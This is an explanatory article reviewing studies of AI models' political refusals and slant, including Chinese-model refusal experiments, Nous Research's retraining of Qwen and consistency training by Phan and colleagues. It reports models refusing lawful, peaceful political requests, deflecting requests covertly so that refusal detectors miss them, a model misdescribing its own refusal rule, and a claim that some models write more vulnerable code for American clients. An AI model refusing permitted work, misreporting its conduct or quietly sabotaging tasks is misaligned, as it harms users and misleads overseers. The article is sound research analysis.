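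A flattering or neutral flyer counted as a refusal, and the automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 replies. The rates for individual models are less dependable, because the report's text and one of its tables give conflicting figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models. The remaining models differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively, and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

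Taiwan doesn't fit the explanation that the models picked up these countries' speech laws from their training text. It protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model treats anything connected with China as politically sensitive. Safety training could also explain much of the overall gap between restrictive and permissive places, since a protest flyer can put its author in danger in Saudi Arabia and seldom does in Chile. When models said there were no good reasons to protest, their reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of 232 cases for restrictive places and 18 of 145 for permissive ones. That fits the safety explanation, although the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to causes.

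The refusals also don't simply follow from the models' opinions. Asked whether to support the authorities in a restrictive place, Llama 4 Maverick said no every time it answered, nearly always citing human rights. Yet it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Those refusals protect a government that the model's stated opinion goes against, so a developer who changed the opinion would have no particular reason to expect the model to write more of these flyers.

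### Are Chinese models different?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four models developed in China with four developed in the United States. They first asked whether the Chinese models are especially prone to refusing political requests, or just refuse more in general. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity and computed

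$$D = (P_{\text{CN}} - N_{\text{CN}}) - (P_{\text{US}} - N_{\text{US}})$$

where $P$ is a group's refusal rate for the political requests and $N$ its rate for the others. $D$ came to 18.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them give a gap at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed $D$ to −0.9. This is why Liu and colleagues report only limited support for a distinctive pattern among Chinese models as a group.

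The other experiment gave much clearer results because it compared each model with itself. It used 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Only the names of the cities and the word for the government changed between versions of a request.

| Share of requests refused | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
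| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The US models also refused requests about China more often, though far less often than the Chinese models did.

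The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising other people and 32.6% of requests for help with solitary work such as writing or research. The difference was just as large when the activity supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). For non-political events such as a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. A model that had simply absorbed a lot of pro-government writing should help with a pro-government rally. The refusals look more like the result of a rule against political organising. Research on Chinese censorship has found that the state's censors also care more about organising than about criticism.

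Neither study shows that training data caused the refusals, because both looked only at finished models. A developer's country affects the laws it must obey, the text it collects, the example conversations it writes and the filters it runs, and any of these could produce the pattern. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content-review system, which works outside the model, as refusals. State media in pretraining data may contribute, but neither study varied it.

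When Liu and colleagues ran the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers deflected the request without openly declining it, compared with 2% in English. A detector that looks for open refusals would miss most of these, so a model retrained to stop saying "I can't help with that" could still withhold help.

### Giving a Chinese model "Western values"

Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, tried to remove the slant from one such model. It trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B on a further 52.8 million tokens and named the result Arete-27B, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. The share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the level of the Western models Nous tested. Nous also says the model kept its ability to carry out tasks.

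Both figures come from the lab's own evaluation. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* reports that an earlier Nous model also came top in a test Nous had created, which measured willingness to answer. It scored 57.1%, against 17.67% for GPT-4o. A lab's own test can be sound, but people who know what a test looks for tend to choose training examples that resemble it, and this may explain part of the fall to 1%. The claim would be much stronger if the result held on someone else's questions, in Chinese as well as English.

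Nous says it wanted "to reinforce Western values", a phrase that Cybernews repeats without defining it. The article's example is the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, which the retrained model is supposed to describe truthfully. That is a matter of historical accuracy, which many people outside the West want too. "Western values" could also cover contested opinions about markets or foreign policy, where retraining would replace one slant with another. Nous Research called its earlier Hermes 4 models "neutrally aligned", which is a different goal. If the new test counts only Chinese state messaging, a model that had switched to American state messaging would also score 1%.

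A model could keep all its skill after retraining but become more or less willing to use it, so the result on task ability doesn't show whether other behavior changed. Comparing how Qwen3.8-27B and Arete-27B respond to harmful requests, detailed instructions and orders to stop would show whether anything besides the political answers had changed. Cybernews reports no such comparison.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

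Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence about spread in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They tried to reduce bias that shows up only when one compares two answers. For instance, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity, but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered a narrower critique of specific doctrines and movements. Neither answer looks especially partisan on its own.

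They trained Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts rewarded direct, substantial help. For the other half, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same question and gave the highest balance score to an answer midway between them. The reward for these prompts was

$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

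Because the two scores multiply, a perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question earns little.

| Qwen3-14B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treats requests from opposing sides alike | 82% | 98% |
| Refuses | 4% | 0% |
| Mentions the opposing view when asked for one side | 39% | 43% |
| Balanced tone across paired topics | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness across paired topics | 51.6% | 95.1% |

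The first three rows come from a test that Anthropic had published, so they are more independent than Nous's figures. The last two come from the researchers' own set of 50 paired topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A Gemini model judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged them afterwards, so the trained model couldn't score well just by learning to give answers the Gemini model rated highly.

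The fall in refusals from 4% to 0% probably came from the reward for helpfulness rather than from removing the slant. Phan and colleagues explain that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, because a model that says little to either side is treating both alike. Rewarding helpfulness has the opposite effect. A developer who trained only for balance could therefore end up with a less compliant model.

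Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on political even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website. The model's score for balanced tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The effects of the training spread beyond the training prompts. When Qwen had to choose between 136 proposals for US policy, its answers moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where the researchers' simulations of Joe Biden and Mitt Romney scored −9.4 and +9.5. This shift is close to what the training had rewarded, which was answers midway between left and right.

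A test of how the model values lives is further from the training task. It offers choices between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups, and works out how many people in one group the model treats as equal to a given number in a reference group. If $r_i$ is that exchange rate for group $i$ and $S$ is the set of groups, the average distance from equal treatment is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left|\log_{10} r_i\right|$$

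For race, with white people as the reference group, $\ell$ fell from 1.58 to 0.52. Before training, the model valued white lives at about 38 times those of other groups on average ($10^{1.58}$), and after training the typical gap was about a factor of 3.3. That is a large change on a subject the training didn't directly address, though race is related to American politics. The answers are also stated choices about imaginary people, so they don't show that the model would act differently when given a job.

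Political refusals can also change separately from other refusals. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports removing a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics while its refusals of harmful requests stayed almost unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that a model has a single level of obedience that changes with its politics.

### Does political context make a model write worse code?

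Nous's other reason for retraining Chinese models is that their politics may affect ordinary work. Cybernews quotes the lab as saying that several studies found that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when they believe they are acting for an American entity. The article names one study, by Booz Allen Hamilton, and reports that some Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code "under certain conditions".

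If this holds up, it matters more for compliance than any of the refusal rates. The model would be accepting a request unrelated to politics and doing it badly because of who was asking, yet a count of refusals would show full compliance.

However, the people making the claim have an interest in it. Booz Allen Hamilton is an American consulting firm that works mainly for the US government, and Nous has built a replacement for the kind of model it criticises. The finding may still be true, but these interests make it important to know which models were affected, by how much, and whether researchers with no stake get the same result. The press account gives no rates, so the claim is only weak evidence so far.

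An innocent explanation is also possible: any model may write worse code when the prompt contains irrelevant material about geopolitics. A fair test would include American models and keep the programming task and prompt length the same, changing only the client, say from an American hospital to a Brazilian or a Chinese one. If a model wrote vulnerable code 20% of the time for one client and 25% for another, researchers would need roughly 1,100 programs per client to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

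Running the same test on Qwen3.8-27B and Arete-27B would show whether political retraining removes the effect. If Arete wrote equally safe code for every client and Qwen didn't, that would be good evidence that removing a political slant had changed unrelated behavior. If both wrote worse code for Americans, the retraining would have changed the model's answers about China without fixing the more serious problem.

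### Is the slant a thin late layer?

Nous concludes that the bias in Chinese models is shallow: "It is applied late, it is applied thin". It takes little training to remove, which suggests that it is shallow in one sense. But how easily later training can reverse a behaviour is weak evidence of when the model learned it. If state media in pretraining accounted for 15 of the 22 percentage points of propaganda, and post-training for the other 7, fifty million well-chosen tokens might still cancel both and produce the same final score of 1%.

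Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 noticeably more favourable to China with a sixteenth of the text that Nous used. Llama 2's earlier view of China presumably came mostly from Meta's pretraining. Small amounts of text at the end of training have large effects whether the behaviour they replace was learned early or late, so these effects don't show that the earlier behaviour was learned late.

A better test would be to give Nous's questions to the base version of Qwen, before any post-training. If the base model repeated state messaging, the slant would have come at least partly from pretraining. Nous could also train Arete further on unrelated Chinese text. If the propaganda returned, that would suggest the retraining had suppressed the slant without removing it.

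For refusals, Nous's account is more convincing. A model learns to decline requests as an assistant in post-training, and a filter around the model can add more refusals. Pretraining may still influence which subjects the model refuses to help with. The US models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 22.9% of lawful requests about China and none of the same requests about foreign democracies. The four models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it seems unlikely that even two of these companies deliberately taught their models that distinction. More likely, the models learned from ordinary text that political activity in China is dangerous, and their general caution led them to refuse.

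The slant in opinions probably comes at least partly from pretraining. OLMo 3's base model already leaned left, and Phan and colleagues' training moved Qwen's policy choices only about a third of the way to the centre of their scale. But that training used 1,000 prompts and was a much smaller intervention than Nous's, so the result doesn't show that the remaining slant would persist after more training.

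### Did anyone ask the retrained models about themselves?

None of these studies was designed to measure self-description. The Oversight Board still collected some self-descriptions, because models often explained a refusal by stating a rule about their own behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong account of its conduct when it declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president and said that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers that the researchers requested against Donald Trump, and all five against King Charles. The Board quotes such replies but didn't score how often they were false.

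Phan and colleagues came closer to a measurement in one part of the life-valuation test, which values 64 public figures and AI agents relative to "You". The average distance from equal treatment fell from 1.55 to 1.18, or from a factor of about 35 to about 15. The trained model may have put its own value closer to theirs, but the formula takes absolute values, so the average doesn't show whether the model rated itself above or below them. This interpretation also assumes that the model took "You" to mean itself, and the result doesn't cover work, monitoring or shutdown.

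Anyone with access to Qwen3.8-27B and Arete-27B could ask both models those questions. The comparison would also require a third copy as a control, trained on 52.8 million tokens of non-political conversation, because many kinds of fine-tuning can make a model drop its stock disclaimers.
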